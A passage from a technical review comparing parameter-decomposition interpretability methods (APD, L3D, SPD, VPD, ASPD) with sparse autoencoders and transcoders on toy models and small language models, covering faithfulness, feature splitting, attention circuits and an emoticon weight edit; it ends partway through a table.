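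Their tentative explanation is that the inputs interfere with each other. If x₁ and x₂ are both 1, the idealised network outputs 1.45 for each instead of 1. APD trains on the network's actual outputs, so it has to reproduce such errors, which conflicts with the simplicity penalty. The five-input version was also brittle, and worked only after a change to the attributions that did not help elsewhere.

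### Functions spread over neurons and layers

Two more APD toy models are trained to compute x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs with only 50 neurons. A fixed random matrix maps the inputs into a 1,000-dimensional residual stream, and its transpose maps the result back to 100 outputs. One network has all 50 neurons in a single layer, and the other has 25 in each of two layers, where a function can depend on both.

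APD mostly found one component per input, including components that spanned both layers of the two-layer network. To test the components, Braun and colleagues switched off half of them at a time in the one-layer network. The output usually changed little if the component for the active input stayed on, but the error rose sharply if they removed it. Some components also helped compute the output for a second input, more often in the two-layer network.

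Getting these results often took extensive tuning. The user has to tell APD roughly how many components an input needs, and the result suffers if the number is too high or too low. Researchers can work out this number for a toy model from the way they generate the data, but for a language model it is one of the things they would hope to learn from the decomposition. Braun and colleagues had less trouble with tuning in their larger toy models, and suspect that interference in very small networks made the problem worse.

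### Decomposing gradients instead of weights

In *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (April 2025), Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey decompose gradients instead of the weights themselves. Their method, L3D, takes the difference between the network's output on one input and its output on another chosen at random, and computes the gradient of that difference with respect to the weights. It then learns a set of low-rank directions in parameter space, a few of which should be enough to reconstruct the gradient for any such pair. The directions needn't add up to the original weights. They show which weight changes would affect the network's output on a given input, but unlike APD's components, they can't be run on their own.

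On the five-input toy model of superposition, L3D found one direction per input, nearly parallel to the right columns, though its reconstructions of the gradients had an error of 19%. A second toy model is more informative because the researchers set the coefficients it had to learn. They trained a ten-input network to compute Ax, where the entries of A were random numbers between 0 and 3. The parts for different inputs have to share weights, unlike in the first model. L3D found one part per input, with an error of 6.4%. Multiplying the weights along each part's main path gave estimates of the entries of A, up to a scale factor, that correlated with the true values at r² = 0.92.

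In a third network, 30 inputs switched on and off in groups of five, so each part should have had rank 5. L3D recovered the groups, but rank-1 directions represented the network almost as well as rank-5 ones, so researchers can learn little from the fit about how large a mechanism is.

The hardest toy network squared each of five inputs, using four hidden layers of ten neurons. L3D again found one part per input, but with an error of 32%. Chrisman and colleagues attribute the error mostly to a setting that allowed each input only half a part on average. When they moved the weights some distance along each direction, mainly the expected outputs changed. This result matters because gradients don't reliably predict the effects of large changes to the weights.

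The last test was on an attention block from a language model with eight million parameters. With 100 directions, the error was 40%. Many directions looked interpretable, including one that mostly affected the word after "Thank". But there was no baseline, so we can't say whether an SAE would have found the same things.

### What SPD fixed

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, returned to APD's toys in June 2025 and replaced the parts that had caused trouble. With SPD's learned importance values, the user no longer has to guess how many components are active, and its random removals replace APD's gradient estimates. Because its pieces have rank one from the start, SPD also doesn't need the simplicity penalty that seems to have shortened APD's components. The scores improved:

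| Toy model of superposition | APD: direction, length | SPD: direction, length |
|---|---|---|
| 5 inputs, 2 dimensions | 0.998, 0.893 | 1.000, 0.993 |
| 40 inputs, 10 dimensions | 0.996, 0.935 | 1.000, 1.010 |
| 5 inputs, with a hidden identity matrix | no score | 1.000, 0.992 |
| 40 inputs, with a hidden identity matrix | no score | 1.000, 1.031 |

The last two rows cover new toy models, in which the network multiplies its hidden vector by an identity matrix halfway through. SPD again found one piece per input in W, but it split the identity matrix into only one piece per hidden dimension, which makes two pieces in the smaller network. APD failed to find these mechanisms.

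SPD also handled a three-layer network with 51 neurons and 102 functions to compute, although APD had struggled with anything deeper than two layers. Results on the multi-layer toy networks still varied with the random seed. Bushnaq and colleagues also had to group the rank-one pieces into larger mechanisms, which they could do by eye because they knew which pieces belonged together. In a language model, they would need an algorithm to group them.

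### Problems with the answer key

These tests can show that a method recovers a mechanism when one exists, but not that trained language models consist of such mechanisms. Even showing recovery depends on the researchers having correctly identified the network's mechanism, and in the 100-function toy they twice had reason to doubt that they had.

The first doubt concerned the matrix that carries the neurons' outputs back to the residual stream. APD had divided it into about 100 components, one per input, and Braun and colleagues took that to be correct. SPD divided it into 50 pieces that are nearly all needed on every input, so they form one large mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues now think APD was wrong because of a badly chosen setting. They have decent reasons, including SPD's closer match to the original neurons' contributions, but they admit they hadn't known what to expect. SPD's result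 also depends on a setting. If its penalty on importance is too strong, SPD breaks the matrix into roughly one piece per input, much as APD did, though the reconstruction error also rises, which can warn the user.

The second doubt is whether the network computes more functions than it has neurons. Its designers believed that it did because it beat the alternative of giving 50 functions a neuron each and ignoring the rest. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traces this advantage to an accident of the design. The product of the random matrix and its transpose isn't exactly the identity, so each input leaks into the other outputs, typically with a weight of about 1/√1000, or 0.03. The network's advantage grows with the size of this leakage and vanishes without it. SPD's pieces can still match the weights closely, whatever the weights are for, but the network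 is a poor test of whether a method can find many functions computed by few neurons.

Finding one piece per input is good evidence that the optimisation works, but weak evidence about what training put into the network. When only x₄₂ is nonzero, a matrix that multiplies the inputs directly uses only its 42nd column, whatever its values, so the same split would exist in a network with random weights. L3D's recovery of planted coefficients is more convincing evidence about training, because random weights would not contain those coefficients.

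The researchers also chose some of the expected answers using the same criteria that the methods optimise. Braun and colleagues, for example, regard the five-column split as correct because it is faithful, minimal and simple. Recovering such an answer shows that training can reach the optimum of the method's loss, which is an achievement given how often APD missed it. But tests on the toy model can't establish whether that optimum is the network's mechanism.

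### Would a dictionary have passed the same tests?

None of the four papers reports training an SAE or transcoder on the toy models in its main experiments. This is surprising because the cosine score in the APD and SPD papers comes from a 2022 report, co-written by Lee Sharkey, on using SAEs to recover features from superposition.

An SAE could probably do well on the plain toy model of superposition. If h is the hidden vector Wx, the network's output is ReLU(Wᵀh + b), which has exactly the form of an SAE encoder. With W as the decoder, this SAE reconstructs h perfectly in the worked example when x₁ = 1, using one active feature. When x₁ = 0.5, the reconstruction is only 55% of the correct length, so this SAE has its own shrinkage problem. Its five directions are still correct, though training might not find this SAE. The toy model therefore gives little reason to prefer parameter decomposition.

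The hidden identity matrix is a better place to look for a difference. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a transcoder trained on a linear map is open to feature splitting, while the pieces of a parameter decomposition must sum to the original matrix. The sum alone doesn't prevent splitting. If u₁ to u₅ are the five pentagon directions, scaled to length 1, the identity matrix equals

0.4 × (u₁u₁ᵀ + u₂u₂ᵀ + u₃u₃ᵀ + u₄u₄ᵀ + u₅u₅ᵀ),

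so five pieces, one per input, add up perfectly. But when the hidden vector points along u₁, the first piece supplies only 40% of the output, and the other four together supply the remaining 60%. SPD can't remove them without damage, so it does better with two pieces that are always on. A transcoder has no such constraint. It can have five features, each active for one input and strong enough to do most of the work alone, and its sparsity penalty can favour them.

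The five features would correctly describe which inputs reach the layer, while SPD's two pieces describe what the layer does to them. Someone who wants to know what the layer does has a theoretical reason to prefer SPD here, but the size of the advantage can't be measured without a transcoder trained on the same network.

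## Parameter decomposition and transcoders on the same language model

In April 2026, a team from Goodfire and their collaborators published *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, which applies VPD to a small language model and compares the result with per-layer and cross-layer transcoders trained on the same model. The model has four layers and 67 million parameters, and it learned to predict text from the Pile, a large public collection. The team decomposed the 24 weight matrices inside its layers, which hold about 28 million of the parameters. They left out the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into predictions. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) had applied SPD to small transformers, but the Goodfire team say that nobody had yet applied it to a full language model.

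### Masks, importance and the five losses

For each weight matrix W, VPD learns read vectors v and write vectors u such that

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ,

where Δ is the correction term. On an input x, a subcomponent contributes (v · x)u. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which lets VPD separate mechanisms in superposition.

A second network, which trains at the same time, computes each subcomponent's causal importance g from the model's activations. The multiplier between g and 1 that VPD applies to the subcomponent is called a mask:

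m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r can be anything from 0 to 1. Δ always has an importance of 0.

There are too many combinations of r values to test them all. VPD draws each r at random for stochastic masks, as SPD does, and uses gradient ascent for adversarial masks to find the values that change the predictions most.

Testing combinations matters because subcomponents can cancel each other out. Suppose that, at some token, subcomponent A adds 3 to the score of the next word and subcomponent B subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a method that only tested removing them together could mark both as unimportant. But removing either one alone changes the score by 3, so VPD should mark both as important.

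Random masks can detect this, but they underestimate the damage when many subcomponents are involved. Suppose 100 subcomponents are marked as unimportant, of which 50 add 0.1 to the score and 50 subtract 0.1. Random masks typically move the score by about 0.3, but keeping all the subcomponents that add and removing all those that subtract moves it by 5. The adversarial search is meant to find such combinations.

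It can also be too strict. In a network with many circuits in superposition, idle circuits may each add a little noise, which normally cancels out. A search that chose new masks for every input would always make this noise add up, and VPD would have to mark every idle circuit as important. When the team evaluate a decomposition, they therefore make the search use the same values of r for every text in a batch, so that it has to find faults that affect many inputs. During training they use a version that needs less compute, which keeps one set of values from batch to batch and improves it by three gradient steps on each batch.

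The requirement also rules out a decomposition that amounts to a lookup table. Such a decomposition has one component for each training input, which reproduces the network's output on that input and has importance 1 there and 0 everywhere else. One more component, which has importance 0 on every input, makes the total match the original weights. Suppose the network is a single weight of 2 and there are three training inputs. The components could be 2, 2, 2 and −4. They add up to 2, and each input needs only one of them, so the decomposition is perfectly accurate and very sparse, but it has three mechanisms where the network has one. It fails under partial removals. If we keep the first two components and remove the rest, the weight becomes 4 and the output doubles.

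In a decomposition that passes the test, the subcomponents that explain the model's output on one input and those that explain it on another should also work on both inputs when combined. Researchers could then build explanations of general behaviour from explanations of single predictions.

VPD's training loss has five terms:

| Term | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Stochastic reconstruction | KL divergence from the original predictions under random masks |
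| Adversarial reconstruction | The same divergence under the most damaging masks the search finds |
| Importance minimality | The sum of gᵖ over subcomponents and tokens |
| Frequency minimality | Subcomponents that are important at many tokens |
| Size of the remainder | The mean squared entry of Δ |

The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which brings the third term closer to counting the subcomponents in use.

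The fourth term is VPD's simplicity penalty. The team had noticed that one subcomponent sometimes did two unrelated jobs, depending on whether v · x was strongly positive or strongly negative. The importance term does not favor splitting these jobs, because it penalizes one subcomponent needed at eight tokens as much as two needed at four tokens each. The frequency term adds a penalty of n log₂(1 + n) for a subcomponent that is fully important at n tokens, which gives 8 log₂ 9 ≈ 25.4 for the single subcomponent and 2 × 4 log₂ 5 ≈ 18.6 for the pair. The team motivate this formula with an argument about description length, but they arrived at it largely by trial and error.

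### How much of the model the subcomponents reproduce

The team gave VPD 38,912 subcomponents, and about a quarter of them (9,972) were alive at the end of training, meaning that their average importance was above one in a million. At a typical token, 205 have an importance above zero, or eight or nine per matrix, while the matrices can have a rank of up to 768. The number per token differs a lot between layers, with 19 in the second layer and 92 in the last.

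The team tested how much of the model's ability these subcomponents capture by leaving out Δ and measuring the loss on new text under several kinds of mask. They also converted each loss into "pretraining compute recovered", the share of the original training run that the model needed to reach that loss.

| Subcomponents in place | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
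| All of them | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with g above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with g above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each one multiplied by g | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with g above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The figure for the 205 subcomponents alone is about 12%. The 27% is for random masks, which leave half of each unneeded subcomponent in place on average, so it doesn't describe a sparse explanation.

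The compute percentage makes the rise in loss from 2.71 to 2.94 sound worse than it is. The rise means that the model gives the correct next token about a fifth less probability, on a geometric average. The percentage is so low because the model trained on about 52 billion tokens, nearly 800 per parameter, and its loss seems to have been falling slowly by the end. Even the rise of 0.01 from leaving out Δ is equivalent to losing 18% of the compute. The team point out that an SAE with 16 million latents recovered 10% when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4, whereas VPD replaces whole layers throughout the model. They also warn that the comparison assumes the two models had similarly efficient training runs, which may not be true. I would give the percentage little weight, since the losses themselves are more informative.

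The adversarial results are more worrying. The longer the search runs, the worse the masks it finds:

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, setting all the decomposed matrices to zero gives a divergence of about 67. So there are combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents whose removal ruins the model's predictions. The search had to use the same values of r for all 128 texts in the batch, so it can't have succeeded just by tuning the masks to one text. It would help to know whether masks found on one batch do as much damage on new text.

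The adversarial term in the loss helps. In a control run without it, the loss was much higher when r was small, meaning that the masks removed most of each unneeded subcomponent. The team would like more robustness than they got, but they have no principled way to say how much is enough. For now, they suggest that a decomposition should survive the removals people are likely to make when they study or edit the model. That standard may be enough for a single edit, but it is less reassuring for the plan to combine many local explanations into a general one. The team say it is unclear whether this decomposition is robust enough for that.

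### Loss against sparsity

For the transcoder comparison, the team replaced all four MLPs at once and measured how much the loss rose. This tests only eight of the 24 matrices, since the transcoders don't cover attention. The transcoders used BatchTopK, a version of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents across a batch instead of the number at each token. Their dictionaries had about 4,000 or 32,000 latents, with an average of 8 to 64 active.

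Active parts are hard to count fairly because they differ in size. A latent in a per-layer transcoder has an encoder vector and a decoder vector of 768 numbers each, or 1,536 in total. A VPD subcomponent in an MLP connects the residual stream to 3,072 neurons, so it has 768 + 3,072 = 3,840 numbers. VPD also needs subcomponents from two matrices to reproduce one MLP. A cross-layer latent in the first layer writes to four layers, so it too has 3,840 numbers. The team therefore counted in three ways: active parts per module, active parts that contribute to each MLP's output, and total active parameters. VPD had the lower loss for a given amount of activity by all three counts.

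However, VPD was trained on the model's final predictions, while the transcoders were trained to reproduce each MLP's output. The test measured prediction quality, which favoured VPD, so the team trained new transcoders to match the final predictions too.

These transcoders can train under different conditions. When the first MLP is swapped for a transcoder, its errors enter the residual stream. The transcoders in later layers can take in this altered stream, or they can take in a clean copy from the original model. A third option is to replace only one MLP at a time. The rises in loss for per-layer transcoders and VPD were:

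| Method | Tested as it trained | Tested under other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on clean inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 with earlier errors included |
| Transcoders trained with earlier errors included | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 on clean inputs |
| Transcoders trained one layer at a time | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 with all four in place |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

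VPD loses its lead when transcoders are trained and tested on clean inputs. With 16 active latents per layer, these transcoders raised the loss by 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD. But they did far worse than VPD when the test conditions changed, and cross-layer transcoders showed the same pattern.

The team take this as evidence that VPD is more faithful. A transcoder that had learned what its own MLP does should work about equally well in all three tests. Transcoders trained with earlier errors included seem to have also learned to correct those errors, which the MLP itself doesn't do. The team think VPD's loss is higher because it doesn't compensate in this way. They also say they could get almost perfect reconstruction from the important subcomponents alone by training for it directly, but this wouldn't mean they had captured more of the model's computation.

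This argument is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of decomposing weights from the effect of varied training. VPD is trained with random masks on random subsets of the matrices, which exposes it to many kinds of disturbance, while each transcoder was exposed to only one. The team gives this varied training as one reason for VPD's stability. A transcoder trained on a mixture of clean and altered inputs would be a better comparison, and it might be much less brittle.

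Some of VPD's own results are also puzzling. Keeping only the subcomponents with g above 0 in all 24 matrices raised the loss by 0.23, but doing the same in the MLPs alone raised it by at least 0.32. Replacing one MLP at a time raised the loss nearly as much as replacing all four, although we would expect separate errors to add up. The evaluations may have used different text or settings, or the effects of removals in different matrices may partly cancel out, which VPD's masks are supposed to prevent.

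In their announcement, *Linkpost interpreting language model parameters*, Goodfire's researchers say that VPD compares "somewhat favourably" with transcoders, which seems about right.

### Whether people can make sense of the parts

Sparse parts are of little use if nobody can tell what they do, so the team used intruder detection to measure how interpretable the parts are. They showed a language model several pieces of text that activate a given part and one that doesn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The task is easier when the texts that activate a part have more in common.

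VPD subcomponents scored about as well as transcoders trained in the usual way, on each MLP's output, and better than transcoders trained on the final predictions. But the team ignored importance values below 0.1, and VPD's scores were much lower without that cut-off. The team defends the cut-off by noting that the loss rises only from 2.94 to 2.95 when the weaker subcomponents are left out. If those subcomponents do so little, leaving them out of the test seems fair.

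Considering these results together with the losses, VPD has an advantage on this model, though a narrower one than appeared in the first comparison. A transcoder could match VPD's interpretability or achieve a lower loss, but it needed a different training objective for each. VPD did reasonably well on both with a single decomposition.

VPD also trained on about 26 times as many tokens as each transcoder (about 13 billion versus 500 million). More data might not have helped the transcoders much, but we can't tell from this comparison.

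### Feature splitting and repeatability

VPD should have its clearest advantage over transcoders in avoiding feature splitting. As in the toy model with a hidden identity matrix, VPD can't treat narrow pieces as unimportant if switching them on or off changes the output, whereas a transcoder's inactive latents stay off.

The team trained VPD with half, the same, twice and four times the number of subcomponents in the main run. The number of live subcomponents stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (counted on a different basis from the 9,972 above), and sparsity and loss hardly changed. In the transcoders, the number of live latents grew almost in proportion to dictionary size. The team say they have seen the same pattern in every model they have decomposed, including toy models and a two-layer model trained on simple stories.

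SPD earlier showed splitting in a toy network when the importance penalty was too strong. *Linkpost interpreting language model parameters* attributes this to a mathematical bug that let importance values go below zero. Fixing the bug largely removes the splitting.

More live latents could mean that a larger transcoder is finding new features instead of splitting old ones. The team checked this by comparing output vectors, counting two as a match if their cosine similarity was above 0.5. Of the live latents in the 4,000-latent per-layer transcoder, 57.0% had more than one match in the 32,000-latent version. For VPD, only 2.7% of the subcomponents in the smallest run had more than one match in the largest.

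The first figure is good evidence that transcoders split features. The second is weaker evidence that VPD doesn't, because VPD's runs don't resemble each other much, and a subcomponent with no close match in the other run counts as unsplit. The flat number of live subcomponents is better evidence that VPD doesn't split features.

The team measured this lack of resemblance by repeating each method with five random seeds. For each part in one run, they found the most similar part in another run and averaged the cosine similarities:

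| Method | Average best match between seeds |
|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoder, trained on MLP outputs | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, trained on MLP outputs | 0.61 |
| VPD, read vectors | 0.52 |
| VPD, write vectors | 0.48 |
| Per-layer transcoder, trained on final predictions | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, trained on final predictions | 0.35 |
| VPD, whole subcomponents | 0.28 |

The similarity between VPD's vectors from different runs is well above its starting value of 0.13, so the runs learn something in common. But ordinary transcoders are much more consistent across runs. This is a concern for a method meant to find the network's own mechanisms, because two runs that produce different sets of mechanisms can't both have found the only correct one.

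The team reply that there may not be only one correct set. Networks are so degenerate that many decompositions could be equally faithful, and they care more about faithfulness than about agreement between seeds. Repeatability doesn't prove much by itself, since two transcoders trained on the same activations may agree because both have learned the structure of the data. But if many decompositions are equally good, researchers need to know which of their conclusions would hold with a different seed, because a claim about one particular subcomponent might not.

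VPD would also have trouble telling apart many circuits in the same layer if the model used all of them at every token, according to one of its developers in the discussion under the announcement. Its losses reward it for finding parts that are unnecessary at most tokens. It can still find a single mechanism that is always in use.

### An outside test on larger models

Everything so far comes from VPD's developers and concerns one small model. Their follow-up work doesn't add another comparison with dictionaries. In *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a Goodfire researcher uses the same decomposition to change the model's behaviour. When a commenter asks whether an SAE would have done as well, the researcher replies that this would be hard to test because SAE directions aren't directions in weight space and the equivalent edit is unclear.

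In *Weights Read and Write Features*, three researchers at the University of Florida run VPD on larger models as a baseline for the method they introduce, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD). ASPD jointly learns a sparse dictionary of activations and a set of rank-one pieces of a weight matrix. Each dictionary feature switches one piece on or off. The pieces have to reproduce the matrix's output, whereas VPD evaluates only the model's final predictions.

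They also included a transcoder, which they treat as a kind of parameter decomposition. If a transcoder approximates a single matrix, a feature with encoder vector v, decoder vector u and no bias contributes ReLU(v · x)u. This equals (v · x)u when v · x is positive and zero otherwise, so the feature acts as a rank-one piece of a matrix that can switch off. The transcoder lacks VPD's requirements that the pieces add up to the original matrix and that including any combination of unneeded pieces does no harm.

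The researchers decomposed one matrix in each of three models. They ran an intruder test and also tested whether the pieces were useful for editing. For the editing test, they trained a separate SAE on the matrix's output, chose one SAE feature, and removed the pieces that seemed to affect it most. They then measured how concentrated the change was on that feature, as a ratio to the result of removing the same number of pieces at random, so a score of 1 is no better than random.

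| Measure and method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder score: VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Intruder score: transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Intruder score: ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Edit ratio: VPD | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Edit ratio: transcoder | 3.0 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| Edit ratio: ASPD | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |

On the two larger models, VPD's intruder scores are at or close to the 0.20 expected from guessing. Applying the importance cut-off that helped in Goodfire's test didn't fix this. The researchers suspect that VPD gets too weak a signal from the final predictions of a deep model. But when they added a loss on the matrix's own output, the scores rose only to 0.43, 0.25 and 0.24, so the weak signal can't be the whole explanation.

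This result doesn't settle how well VPD works. The researchers were testing a competitor to their own method, and the editing test defines success in terms of SAE features, which VPD is not designed to match. Their settings also differed greatly from Goodfire's. For the GPT-2 matrix, they used 24,576 subcomponents, while Goodfire used 3,072 for a matrix of the same shape and advises staying within about a factor of two of the number the model needs. They aimed for 32 active subcomponents per matrix, whereas Goodfire's decomposition averages eight or nine, and they trained on 2 billion tokens rather than 13 billion. According to Goodfire's instructions, the importance penalty and both learning rates usually need extensive tuning for each new model.

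Still, the transcoder did better than VPD on both measures in all three models, without any such difficulty. In their announcement, VPD's developers call parameter decomposition "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". The Florida results suggest at least that other researchers can't yet apply the method to a model with billions of parameters and expect it to work.

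## Attention circuits and weight edits obtained from parameter decomposition

Goodfire compared VPD with transcoders only on the MLPs, because transcoders don't decompose attention. The best candidates for findings that dictionaries missed therefore come from the attention layers. In their announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, VPD's developers say that SAEs and transcoders have historically struggled with attention. In its VPD explainer, Goodfire goes further and claims that no earlier method could automatically identify attention computations spanning several heads.

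In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, an earlier test of parameter decomposition on attention, SPD recovered the expected two-step circuit from a toy model trained to continue repeated sequences. The VPD team instead looked for unknown mechanisms in their four-layer language model, which has six attention heads per layer.

### How an attention score splits into pairs

An attention head computes a query vector for the current token and a key vector for each token up to that point. The dot product of the query with a key is the attention score for that token. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the head uses these weights to average information from the tokens.

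The queries and keys come from multiplying the residual stream by two weight matrices. VPD writes each matrix as a sum of rank-one subcomponents, so every score becomes a sum over pairs of one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent. In head h, a pair contributes

(x · v_Q) × (u_Q,h · R u_K,h) × (y · v_K).

Here x and y are the residual stream vectors at the current token and the other token, and v_Q and v_K are the read vectors of the two subcomponents. The vectors u_Q,h and u_K,h are the parts of their write vectors that belong to head h. The model represents position with R, a rotation that depends on the distance between the tokens. The outer factors depend on the text, but the middle factor depends only on the weights and the distance. Apart from the small correction terms, the contributions add up to the head's score.

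Suppose the query factor is 2, the key factor is 3 at two earlier tokens, one and five positions back, and the middle factor is 0.5 for the nearer token and 0.1 for the farther one. The pair adds 3 to the nearer token's score and 0.6 to the farther token's. If nothing else contributes, and we ignore a constant that scales all scores, the nearer token gets about 11 times (e^2.4) as much attention.

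One subcomponent can act in all six heads, because the model stacks their query matrices into a single matrix and does the same with their key matrices. In the second layer, VPD found 15 live query subcomponents and 48 live key subcomponents, so 720 pairs can contribute to each head's scores.

### Attention to the previous token

Many language models have an attention head that attends mostly to the previous token. The VPD team found one in the second layer by averaging attention over many texts, which required no decomposition. This head puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, and several other heads in the layer also put a substantial share there. The team wanted to know whether these heads shared a mechanism.

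They began with the largest query subcomponent and the largest key subcomponent in the layer, which are also the ones most often important, at 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens respectively. Both have their largest weights in the main previous-token head but also substantial weights in other heads. They found that the middle factor was strong at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones, and that this pattern held in several heads.

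They then tested the pair with two interventions. First, they removed query subcomponents one at a time. Removing the one that is nearly always active sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while removing any of the others had no distinguishable effect. Second, on individual prompts, they subtracted only this pair's contribution from the attention scores, and attention to recent tokens collapsed across the heads that had shown it.

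Finally, the team tested whether the heads carry the same information forward by comparing the parts of the residual stream that they read from and write to, giving more weight to directions in which the activations vary. The parts they read from overlapped about as much as they would for random matrices, or slightly less, and the parts they write to overlapped slightly more. This suggests that the heads collect different information from recent tokens, perhaps because one head can't carry it all, but the team describe the effects as very weak.

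The interventions are strong evidence that this pair drives attention to recent tokens, but weaker evidence that the heads work together. If two heads read from the same direction, we can stack their rank-one pieces into one piece that is still rank-one. VPD's penalties favour doing so when both pieces are important at the same tokens, because one subcomponent incurs a smaller penalty than two. A subcomponent that spans several heads therefore shows that they read a common signal, but each head may use it in a separate computation.

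The signal in this case is important almost everywhere, so it may act much like a constant, which the rotation turns into a preference for nearby tokens. If so, researchers could find it more simply by averaging each head's queries and keys over many texts, then measuring how the scores between these averages depend on distance. This would be a useful baseline because it requires no training.

The team suspect that VPD's decomposition of the second layer is itself "somewhat pathological", partly because its MLP subcomponents interact unusually often. The layer has 848 live subcomponents, while the other layers have between 1,943 and 3,709. VPD's results also vary between random seeds, so it would help to know whether the same pair appears in other runs.

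### Punctuation and "it is"

The two other attention mechanisms the team studied depend more on the text. In one, the query subcomponent that is nearly always active pairs with a key subcomponent that is important at 16% of tokens and responds to brackets, punctuation, newlines and some common words such as "the". The pair directs attention to earlier boundaries in the text, at distances that differ between heads. The team suggest that the model uses this information to close brackets or keep track of quotations, but they didn't trace how later layers use it.

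The other mechanism starts from a query subcomponent that responds to linking verbs such as "is" and "seems". It responds strongly to the verb in "she is", but usually becomes important only when the verb follows a word like "it", "there" or "here". This is because its contribution to the attention score is the product of a query term and a key term, so a strong query has little effect without a matching key. Two key subcomponents match this query, one for "it" and one mainly for "there". The mechanism sometimes wrongly directs attention from a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

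This second case shows what the pairs add to a description of whole heads, because it identifies one condition under which a head attends to a word. It does not illustrate computation spread over many heads well, since the query subcomponent has negligible weight in four of the six heads. The evidence for both cases is interaction strengths and example texts, and does not include ablations like those the team used for the previous-token pair.

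### Two circuits

The team also traced two predictions through the whole model. To estimate how much one subcomponent influenced another on a given prompt, they multiplied the first subcomponent's activation, its causal importance, and the rate at which the second's activation changed with the first's. They blocked the gradient through all other subcomponents so that the estimate included only the direct effect. They then pruned the graph by searching for a small set of subcomponents that preserved the prediction under random and adversarial masks.

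The first prompt is "The princess lost her crown". After "lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. In the strongest pathway, the first layer's MLP processes "princess", and attention in the last layer carries the information that she is female to the position of "lost". Removing the last subcomponent in this pathway changed the model's top prediction to "his". A second pathway responds to the verb "lost" and raises the probability of a pronoun.

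The team pruned the graph again without random or adversarial masks, and got a much smaller one:

| Prediction and pruning method | Subcomponents kept | Original model | Masks equal to importance | Adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "her", pruned with adversarial masks | 150 | 0.586 | 1.000 | 0.443 |
| "her", pruned without them | 6 | 0.586 | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |
| "his" (for "prince"), pruned with adversarial masks | 160 | 0.512 | 1.000 | 0.383 |

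The six subcomponents are enough to produce "her", but many others help determine the model's prediction. The six form the two pathways described above, and they still predict "her" if "lady" replaces "princess". However, the adversarial search destroyed the prediction in only four steps by partially restoring subcomponents that the pruning had discarded, whose effects the six can't suppress.

The same kind of pruning for "The prince lost his crown" also gave six subcomponents, which were less specific to gender than those for "princess". When the team ran the princess prompt with only these six, the model predicted "his". The team suggests that the model predicts a male pronoun unless something contradicts it.

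The second prompt is "< u , v", after which the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. The pruned graph has 158 subcomponents. Attention in the second layer carries information about the opening bracket to "v", partly through the previous-token pair and partly through the punctuation key described above. The second layer's output then helps trigger queries in the third layer that are more specific to brackets. Removing the relevant attention outputs in the third layer reduced the probability of ">" to 0.02 and raised that of ")" from 0.079 to 0.279, so the model still predicted a closing bracket but no longer matched its type to the opening one.

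This circuit also shows that relying on one kind of ablation can be misleading. Removing the second layer's attention outputs from the model reduced the probability of ">" to 0.015. When the team removed them from the pruned graph instead, with the masks set equal to the importance values, the probability stayed close to 1. A researcher who ran only the second test would have concluded that the second layer's attention was unnecessary. The team argue that the same problem probably affects much of the earlier work on circuits, which tested only one way of removing the rest of the network. This warning may be more useful than either circuit, and it also applies to circuits built from heads or dictionary features.

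*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* acknowledges that its circuits are incomplete. An attribution graph shows how strongly one part influenced another on one prompt, but not the function that connects them, so we can't calculate the model's output from the graph alone. Gradients can also mislead. If a head already puts nearly all its attention on one token, a small change to a score has almost no effect, even though removing the input entirely might have a large one. Graphs built from CLTs are incomplete in the same way. Without CLT graphs for the same prompts, we can't tell whether VPD found anything in these circuits that a CLT would have missed.

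### An edit to emoticon prediction

If subcomponents are parts of the network's mechanism, changing one should change the behaviour it supports and little else. One test of this was to try to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, such as ":o". Replacing the prediction after every colon wouldn't work, because colons have many other uses.

They found six subcomponents in the third layer's MLP that respond to the first character of an emoticon but respond little or not at all to the same character elsewhere. They chose one, with read vector v and write vector u, and changed the weight matrix W to

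W′ = W − (u + αe)vᵀ.

Here e is the unit vector in the direction that raises the score of the token "o", and α sets the strength of the edit. The formula has a minus sign because the reading along v is negative on emoticons. If the reading is −4 and α is 3, the edit removes the subcomponent's old output and adds 12e to the residual stream.

The edit worked as intended, but also changed other predictions. To judge these side effects, the team compared it with LoRA, a standard form of fine-tuning that trains a low-rank addition to a weight matrix. They trained the additions to predict "o" after the start of an emoticon while leaving nearby predictions unchanged. They then measured how far the predictions moved from the original model's, for a given probability of "o":

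| LoRA training set | Side effects within 20 tokens of an emoticon | Side effects across the dataset |
|---|---|---|
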